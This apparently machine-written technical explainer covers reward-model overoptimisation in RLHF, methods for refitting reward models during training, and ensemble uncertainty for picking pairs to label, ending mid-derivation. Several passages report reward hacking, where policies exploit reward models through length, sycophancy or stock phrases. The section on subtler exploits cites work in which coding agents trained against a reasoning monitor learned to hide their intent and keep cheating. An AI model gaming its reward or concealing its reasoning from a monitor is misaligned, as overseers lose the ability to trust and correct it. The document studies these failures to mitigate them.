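# Choosing samples to refine a reward model during RLHF, and the effect on overoptimisation

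## Background: reward models and why optimising them goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Automatic scoring costs far less than human judgement and makes it possible to train on many more responses than people could read. But the score only approximates human preferences, and with enough training it keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

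A developer can respond to overoptimisation by collecting new human labels during training and refitting the reward model on them. Labels cost money and take time, so it matters which responses the annotators see. Some methods pick the responses the reward model is most uncertain about, or those whose labels would change its training the most. Whether such choices help depends on how the reward model's score differs from true quality.

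### From a pretrained model to a policy

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which has been trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train this model further on prompts paired with good responses. The resulting SFT model follows instructions reasonably well. But good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to compose an ideal one.

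Reward models therefore learn from comparisons. The SFT model generates two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. The reward model is trained on thousands of such preference pairs. It is usually a pretrained language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next word.

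The last step is policy optimisation. The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. It starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses, known as rollouts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the standard pipeline, no person reads the rollouts.

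To turn comparisons into scores, reward modelling uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in quality:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the winning response, y_l the losing one, and σ the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal qualities give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the parameters θ of a reward model r_θ that make the observed choices most likely, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

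loss(θ) = − log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, the same as a coin toss. The loss falls to 0.127 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.127 if it scores 2 points lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

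Most RLHF systems do not train the policy on r_θ alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

R(x, y) = r_θ(x, y) − τ log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here π_SFT is the SFT model and τ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the SFT model, measured in nats. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. At 10 nats, a response from the policy is typically about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model.

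### What overoptimisation is and where it comes from

Training against a fixed reward model nearly always raises that model's score, the proxy reward, but true quality improves only at first and then often declines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) defines overoptimisation as this pattern, including the milder case in which quality stops improving but doesn't decline.

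The usual explanation is that the reward model is trained on one set of responses and used on another. It learns from pairs written by the SFT model, but policy optimisation applies it to responses from a policy that moves further from the SFT model with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) formalises this. Even with unlimited labelled SFT pairs, the reward model would converge on the parameters that are best for SFT responses. On a later policy's responses, those parameters are generally worse, and never better, than the ones that are best for that policy, so more labels on SFT responses would never close the gap. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgement exactly, which is a safe assumption in practice. Otherwise, one set of parameters would be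 best for all responses. With a finite budget, there are also few or no labels for the kinds of response that the SFT model rarely writes.

The same paper includes a toy example in which the "responses" are points in a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points accurately near the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose and then fell.

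The best-known example in language models is length. Longer SFT responses may tend to be better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then makes its answers much longer than is useful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds sycophancy, where agreeing with the user's stated view earns a high score whether or not the view is correct.

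Not everyone attributes overoptimisation entirely to this mismatch. Lambert, in the slides of his course on RLHF, calls it a problem of measurement, not generalisation, because the policy does get better at the proxy objective, but that objective diverges from what users want. If the reward model is wrong about new kinds of response, labels on those responses can correct it. But if annotators themselves mistake length for thoroughness, as Wang and colleagues say they often do with complex answers, new labels will repeat the error. Refinement by relabelling can therefore address only errors of generalisation, and most experiments on it exclude the annotators' own errors by design.

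### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require human ratings at many points along many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised policies against these smaller models. Because the gold model can score any response without human ratings, they could plot true quality (by definition, the gold score) against distance from the SFT model for entire runs. They shifted the scores so that the SFT model averages zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance.

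For reinforcement learning the gold reward R followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d), where d = √KL

with KL the divergence of the policy from the SFT model and log the natural logarithm. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and have to be fitted to data. The formula cannot hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope, and the authors kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a different curve fitted, d(α − βd). They had chosen that curve from data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results out to 10.

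The peak follows from a short calculation. The derivative of R with respect to d is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, that is, at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting this value of d into the curve gives a peak gold reward of β · exp(α/β − 1). Gold reward returns to zero, the level of the SFT model, when d is e times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

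Take α = 1 and compare two values of β. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any fitted model.

| β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at KL 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Lowering β by a sixth moves the peak to almost four times the KL and raises it by more than half. The last column shows that much of the gain appears even if the policy moves no further than before. Refining a reward model aims to produce this kind of shift. The exponential also makes the peak hard to forecast. With β at 0.31 instead of 0.30, the peak falls at KL 86, so a small error in the fit causes a large error in the advice on when to stop.

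The example holds α fixed because Gao and colleagues could keep it constant for reinforcement learning across reward models of different sizes, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting samples whose noise happens to be high, so gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never turn down. They associate this slower rise with α. They attribute a downturn mainly to the reward model failing outside its training distribution, which β captures.

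It is less certain whether extra labels lower β as reliably as extra parameters do. In the experiment, more data improved gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but there was no clean trend in the coefficients. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Adding new pairs also lowered validation loss much more than repeating old ones. The loss was 0.686 with 2,000 pairs, 0.684 after four passes over the same pairs, and 0.655 after a single pass over 8,000 different pairs.

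The experiment also cast doubt on the KL penalty. Gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings, and later evidence supports the warning. In a similar set-up built from open models, with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped, Coste and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.2 could eliminate overoptimisation of a single reward model, but it significantly reduced final quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found a tuned penalty useful even on top of early stopping. In its chatbot experiments, which combined the two, the penalty raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy against reference answers from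 44.2 to 52.8 per cent. The paper notes that several recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, and that doing the same with a learned reward is risky. In one of its experiments, where a small language model graded school mathematics, the policy's real accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 per cent with one.

### How the curve has held up

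*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

True reward does not always rise and then fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose score is the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks responses correctly, so selecting by score does no harm, no matter how strong the selection. The paper also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among sampled responses. In their analysis, true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and later recover.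 The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors affect the responses that optimisation favours.

The most direct revision to the 2022 experiment concerns the amount of preference data, for which it found no clear law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. This is because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and if qualities follow a bell curve, the best of N draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √log N. They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward tracked √log M with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A plain logarithm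 fitted nearly as well in most cases, and marginally better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding of steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from one end of their range to the other, raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

That study has two limits that matter here. The researchers optimised by selecting and reweighting sampled responses and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that nobody uses any knowledge of the rewards when choosing which pairs to label, so it describes the returns to indiscriminate labelling, which is the baseline that any selection method has to beat. They list adaptive collection as an open question.

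Newer results also differ on policy size. In the 2022 experiment, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with language-model judges that state in text which of two stories is better. When the judges reasoned before their verdict, larger policies peaked sooner. The policy of 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one of 4 billion around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the record at about 460 steps. Both findings can be true because training steps and KL divergence measure different things.

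The same study suggests that accuracy on a fixed test set, a common way to judge a reward model, is a poor guide to how the model will behave in training. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Likewise, a reasoning judge saved at step 250 of its own training, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, worked better as a reward model in training than the same judge saved at step 300, with 82.3 per cent. The gold model was itself a direct-answer judge from the same model family, which may have tilted the comparison, and a small check with a different judge was inconclusive.

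### Signs of overoptimisation without a gold model

Outside controlled experiments, engineers have no gold score to plot. Lambert describes runs that look healthy because training reward keeps climbing, even as scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. Several measurements can reveal this earlier, though some take more resources than others.

The training code already computes KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move did harm. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing KL across optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a similar result at a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling. Harm can also occur at a low KL. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning run in which accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL stayed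 below 0.01. The sample is small, and the true distance may be larger than the logged figure suggests, because some training software logs KL per token rather than per response. Still, an alarm set at a KL of 50 or 100 would not have gone off. KL works best as a measure within a single set-up where the team already knows the KL at which performance starts to fall.

The size of the policy's gradient, which is used to compute each update, is also easy to record. In 2026 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, it rose when reward hacking began. They add that it could be misleading if a reward model were wrong over a broad, flat region. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same data, also needs no new labels. Disagreement tends to be high on unfamiliar responses, but it does not reveal errors that all the models share.

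Capability benchmarks with known answers provide evidence that does not depend on the reward model. By the end of the legal reasoning run, 141 of 320 held-out questions had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, while the answers had grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Average accuracy can hide the early stages of such a decline. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy on competition mathematics without regularisation, accuracy after step 250 rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest group of questions but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the hardest.

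Benchmarks measure style and tone poorly, so somebody has to read the output. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises engineers to look at responses with an unusually high reward but weak independent support. Reading can catch faults that even a gold model misses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' best-scoring story-writing runs, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line.

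The most direct check on a reward model during training is its accuracy on fresh on-policy pairs. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts, annotators mark the better one, and the engineer counts how often the reward model agrees. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports this figure separately from accuracy on a standard dataset because the two can differ. Checks on the policy's own responses do not always find a problem. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared its reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses of a training run, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy over 100 steps, with no sign of drift.

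Human labels make the measurement coarser. Annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to the studies that Coste and colleagues cite, so even an excellent reward model will score well below 100 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy, a sample of 400 pairs gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a fall to 65 per cent would only just be distinguishable from sampling noise. The pairs must also be a random sample of the policy's outputs. Pairs picked because the reward model was uncertain about them are harder than average and would understate its accuracy.

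## Ways to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes

A reward model that ranks the SFT model's responses well may rank the trained policy's responses badly. The most direct remedy is to pay annotators to compare responses from the current policy. The alternatives save money by making more use of existing labels and rollouts, or by replacing annotators with an automatic signal.

| Option | New human labels | Other costs | Main weakness |
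|---|---|---|---|
| Label fresh responses from the current policy | Yes | Generating responses, refitting, keeping annotation quality steady | Slow and expensive |
| Label rollouts saved during training | Yes | Refitting only, since the responses already exist | Older rollouts may no longer resemble the policy |
| Reweight the old labels | No | Computing response probabilities, refitting | Old data may lack the new kinds of response |
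| Derive labels from the models' own outputs | No | Extra sampling and refitting | Confident errors become training labels |
| Update continuously with an automatic checker | No | Training two models at once | Needs tasks with checkable answers |
| Penalise exploits as they appear | No | A judge model that reads every rollout | Works only once an exploit is visible |

### New labels from the current policy

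Collecting fresh comparisons is the oldest of these options. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) traces it to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. Meta did much the same for Llama 2 in 2023, collecting comparisons of the latest chat model's responses before each round of tuning. Meta also tuned Llama 3 over several rounds, each of which combined selecting high-scoring responses, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

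Besides adding to the cost of annotation, repeated data collection makes the whole system harder to run and optimise, according to Lang and colleagues. They also point out that a team has to keep the quality of its data high over a long period.

Much reinforcement learning has moved away from preference reward models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe answer checks in mathematics and unit tests in code as the new standard. For open-ended tasks, they cite reports of rubrics being used for DeepSeek, Kimi and other models. Rubrics are written criteria that a language model applies to each response. A rubric does not become outdated in the way a reward model does, but it covers only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models are still worth having for work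 such as counselling and fiction, where much of what makes a response good is hard to write down. No program can check the answers in these tasks either, so the problem of keeping the reward model up to date remains.

### Reweighting the old labels

In their 2025 paper, Ackermann and colleagues try to get the benefit of new labels from the old dataset. More labels on SFT responses would not cure the mismatch described in the background section. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, instead gives more weight to the old pairs that the current policy, π_i, is more likely to write than the SFT model was. The probability of a labelled pair is the product of four things: the chance of drawing the prompt, the chances of the model writing each of the two responses, and the chance of an annotator preferring the one that won. Dividing this probability under the current policy by the same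 probability under the SFT model cancels the first and last terms, because neither depends on which model wrote the responses. What remains is the importance weight

w = π_i(y_w | x) π_i(y_l | x) / ( π_SFT(y_w | x) π_SFT(y_l | x) )

If the current policy is four times as likely as the SFT model to write the winning response and half as likely to write the losing one, the pair gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The expected weighted loss on SFT pairs equals the expected ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. The weight is always defined because a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

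The difficulty lies in how large the weights can get. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4W·ℜ_N + W·C·√( (2/N) · ln(2/δ) )

where N is the number of labelled pairs, W the largest possible weight, C the largest possible loss on one pair, and ℜ_N a measure of how flexibly the reward model can fit noise, which shrinks as N grows. For a fixed W the bound goes to zero with enough data. But W multiplies both terms, and the second falls only with the square root of N, so a tenfold rise in W takes a hundred times as many labels to offset. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a pair of typical policy responses has a weight of nearly 500 million.

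For language models, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights to reduce variance. They replace the ratio's denominator with a mixture of 90 per cent SFT probability and 10 per cent policy probability, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. No pair can then weigh more than about 1.002, and a pair that has become e^100 times less probable under the policy still weighs about 0.9. They acknowledge that this introduces some bias. It also leaves very little of the theoretical correction.

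In the toy example from the background section, which used the full weights, refitting the reward model every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages. The language model experiments used TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, and a version of the chatbot dataset AlpacaFarm restricted to short exchanges. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. After every 100,000 training samples, the researchers refitted the reward model with the new weights and continued training the same policy. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model, reasoning that the refitted reward model is most accurate near that policy. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference responses in each dataset.

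| Task and policy | SFT model | Standard RL | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

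The gains on summaries are large, and those on chatbot responses are 3 to 4 points. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The summarisation result also held when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, with a win rate of 70.4 per cent after two refits against 57.0 for standard training. In a single run, a fourth refit raised the Pythia 1B policy's win rate only slightly, from 74.4 to 74.9 per cent. Two refits lengthened training by 19 per cent, from 549 to 653 minutes on eight GPUs.

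Much of the improvement came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. In a single-run comparison on TL;DR, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6 per cent and the full method with two refits reached 71.7. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5, which accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening the penalty in standard training also helped, but less than the full method. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points in the main experiment. No reported comparison refits the reward model with equal weights, so the 4.2 points could come from the importance weights or from refitting alone. Raising the flattening exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 made the weights less uniform, but win rates stayed between 70.0 and 74.4 per cent, with no clear trend. The results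 therefore support training in stages more firmly than they support importance weighting.

Even perfect weights cannot supply responses that the dataset lacks. Liu and colleagues note that an optimised policy may come to favour outputs that were rare or absent when annotators labelled the data. Their dataset had 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 responses. If the SFT model shows some behaviour once in 100,000 responses, the data will contain about six examples, too few for a reliable judgement however they are weighted. If the behaviour appears once in a million responses, the data will probably contain no examples of it.

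When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling policy against a fixed reward model, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. A story-writing policy came to use the word "galactic" in nearly every story, whatever the prompt. A dataset of the starting policy's responses would have contained very little evidence about either habit.

Unlabelled responses from the new distribution can partly make up for a lack of labels there. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on labelled text from one domain while also training it to make its internal representations of that domain indistinguishable from those of a second, unlabelled domain. When the labelled text was in English and the unlabelled text was translated into Korean, Thai or Chinese, this raised average accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661,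 close to what labels in the target language achieved. When the labelled text was short arguments and the unlabelled text was full student essays, it raised the rank correlation with human grades from 0.508 to 0.556, but a reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855. A shift caused by optimisation is probably harder to correct for than these shifts between languages and kinds of text, because training favours responses that the reward model overrates.

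### Labels from the models themselves

Another way to avoid annotators is to generate the missing labels with the models. Lang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each instruction from the trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group contained a large enough share of the responses, they took its highest-scoring member as the preferred response and a random response from outside the group as the rejected one. They added these synthetic pairs to the human data, refitted the reward model, and trained a new policy from the SFT model. A second variant trained the reward model to represent two responses to the same instruction similarly, without using synthetic labels.

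With synthetic pairs, the win rate on AlpacaFarm rose from 46.8 to 50.2 per cent with a simulated judge, and from 55.1 to 57.4 per cent with human judges. The test has only 805 instructions, so each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the gains are suggestive at best. Ackermann and colleagues later reimplemented the method and found it worse than standard training in three of four comparisons. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1 per cent against 62.9 for standard training, and its results varied far more between runs. Agreement among samples is reasonable evidence that a factual answer is correct, but it is weaker evidence that a summary is good, and most samples will share any systematic fault the policy has learned.

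The reward model's own scores can also serve as labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score the current policy earns on a prompt. During reinforcement learning, responses that score well above that average become positive examples and those well below it become negative ones, and each update pushes the two groups further apart. A threshold, strict at first and more lenient later, excludes responses close to the average. Mean accuracy over six reward model benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. Policies trained with the improved reward model won 54.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7, after a correction for length.

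These gains are modest but consistent, and they require no extra human labels. However, both methods learn from cases where the models are already confident. If the reward model confidently gives higher scores to responses that contain an apology or a stock phrase, training on its own scores will reinforce the mistake. Selecting samples by uncertainty instead sends human annotators the pairs on which the reward model is least certain.

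*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so that the score can respond to changes in the policy as well as to the text. Its motivating example is a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, and it reports that the activations help identify overoptimised responses. The activations may show that the policy has changed, but they contain no human judgement of whether the change is an improvement.

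### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that updating the reward model alongside the policy can prevent a collapse. It trained the two together on 10,000 maths problems with known answers, and the reward model was given the reference answer with each response it scored. At every step the policy wrote 16 responses to each problem, and a rule-based checker identified correct ones. One of these became the preferred response in a new preference pair. To produce the rejected response, a second language model rewrote the correct solution so that it ended in a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that the answer was wrong.

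The checker suits this job because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct. It also rejected 204 of 549 correct responses, often because the answer was in an unusual format, but this matters little when there are other positive examples to choose from.

When a policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with a fixed reward model, its training reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0 at around step 120, while its accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from 58 to below 52 per cent. Its average over five benchmarks ended at 38.9 per cent, down from 54.9 at the start. With the updated reward model, training reward stayed near 0.5 and the average reached 58.0 per cent. A Llama policy with 1 billion parameters also scored higher with the updated reward model, ending at 42.7 per cent compared with 24.8 with the fixed one.

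The reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed around 89.7 per cent during the updates, close to the fixed version's 89.4. These scores were too similar to predict that only one of the two would lead to a collapse, which is another reason to check accuracy on the policy's own responses.

The updates in *Cooper* worked because a checker separate from the policy and the reward model kept supplying reliable labels. Using the checker directly as the reward gave 57.5 per cent, only half a point less than the full method. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about the danger of keeping a reward model fixed than about how to update one where no checker exists.

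### Penalties for newly discovered exploits

For tasks without a checker, Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its score. Every five training steps, a large language model looks at 32 recent rollouts with their scores and searches for undesirable patterns among those the reward model favours. It can propose one new penalty at a time, with evidence from at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the current list, and the policy trains on

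reward = r_θ(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled rollout triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks and measured quality with outside benchmarks. On both tasks, the penalties raised the peak score and reduced the decline that followed. In counselling, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, and peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80 with penalties. In creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. At the end of training, counselling replies averaged more than four of the listed faults without penalties and fewer than two with them.

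The approach can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several rollouts. It also relies on language models to recognise faults and, in the benchmarks, to measure the improvement, so a fault that all of them miss would remain.

### Whether the policy finds subtler exploits

After an evaluator is repaired, the policy is optimised against the repaired version. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy trained together can develop the same blind spots, so that the score looks good while the remaining faults become harder to see. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked coding agents' written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the reward included the monitor's verdicts, the agents could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. The survey also cites a system called URPO, in which self-generated rewards often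 failed to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

Baldo and colleagues ran a more direct test for preference reward models. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the faults their method had found in counselling. Each pair matched a high-scoring reply that had none of these faults with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they trained a policy against it, the benchmark score still rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, and the exploits were mostly new.

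That result shows that a single round of patching can move the problem elsewhere, but not that the new exploits were subtler or that repeated rounds would fail. The new labels were also automatic and covered only faults already on the list, whereas annotators comparing fresh responses could have objected to anything. In *Cooper*, by contrast, the policy found no comparable exploit while the reward model kept changing. The source of the labels separates the two cases more than the frequency of updates does. *Cooper* used a checker that could correctly judge new responses in any form.

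### When new labels are needed

Some reward models stay accurate without being updated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge's stated probabilities stayed close to the true accuracy on a policy whose answers had not been used to calibrate it. The average gap was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model. The task had definite answers, which leaves less room for a policy to raise its score through style. Human labels are a poor use of money when the reward model is still accurate on fresh responses or a reliable checker exists.

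New human labels become necessary when the policy produces kinds of responses that the old data barely cover and that only people can judge. The old data then contain too few relevant examples for reweighting to work, and labels generated by the models themselves repeat the reward model's existing judgements. Penalties can limit the faults that another model can detect, but people still have to judge the rest.

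Annotators can see only a small share of the rollouts, so a team also has to decide which ones to show them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes a method for reward functions written by hand. People compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the faulty reward with that of a trusted reference policy, and the method then corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high. For a learned reward model, labelling a random sample of pairs is inefficient. If the model's rankings already match the annotators' on 70 per cent of pairs, most of the labels in such a sample will confirm rankings that were already right. The team can find more errors with the same budget if it can tell in advance which pairs the model is likely to rank wrongly.

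## Measuring how uncertain a reward model is

A reward model can rank a pair of responses wrongly because it has learned too little about responses of that kind, a lack of knowledge that researchers call epistemic uncertainty. The model can also disagree with an annotator because people disagree about the pair. Disagreement or chance in the labels is called aleatoric uncertainty, or label noise. New labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so a team paying for labels needs to estimate it separately from label noise.

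### Separating missing knowledge from noisy labels

The usual approach is to fit several reward models that explain the existing labels about equally well and to look for pairs on which their predictions differ. Suppose that there are K models, that model k gives response A a probability p_k of beating response B, and that p̄ is the average of these probabilities. The label is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and its variance splits into two parts:

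p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)² + (1/K) Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

The first sum on the right is the variance between the models, which measures epistemic uncertainty. The second is the noise that would remain in the label even if one of the models were exactly right. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, gives a general form of this decomposition and a version based on entropy.

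Two pairs can both have an average probability of 0.5, and so a total variance of 0.25, but differ in how much of that variance is epistemic. If every model gives A a 0.5 chance of being preferred, the epistemic part is zero, and a label would not favour any model over the others. If half the models give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the noise is 0.09. If the annotator then picks A, the models that gave 0.9 become nine times as credible as the rest. A single reward model that gives 0.5 for both pairs cannot distinguish between these cases.

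Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried selecting samples without separating epistemic uncertainty from label noise. They picked pairs of summaries for which the predicted probability was closest to 0.5, but this did not significantly beat picking at random. They suspect that label noise varied so much from pair to pair that it obscured the epistemic uncertainty.

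### A response's score and a pair's preference

Measuring a reward model's uncertainty by how much the scores for one response vary across an ensemble can give badly misleading results. Suppose three ensemble members score two responses to the same prompt as follows.

| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Lead of A | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
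| 3 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Every member gives A the same 0.62 chance of winning, so the variance of the preference probability is zero. The scores of A average 1.0 and have a variance of (0² + 2² + 2²)/3 = 2.67, which could be mistaken for serious disagreement. This variance comes entirely from the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves each member free to add to all its scores for a prompt.

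Score variance can also be low when the members disagree about which response is better. If they score A and B as (1.0, 0.0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.0, 1.0), the variance of A's score is only 0.17, but the chance that A wins ranges from 0.27 to 0.73. A team that ranked the two pairs by score variance would send annotators the pair whose winner is less uncertain.

The two quantities differ because scores within a member move together. The variance of A's lead is

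Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B)

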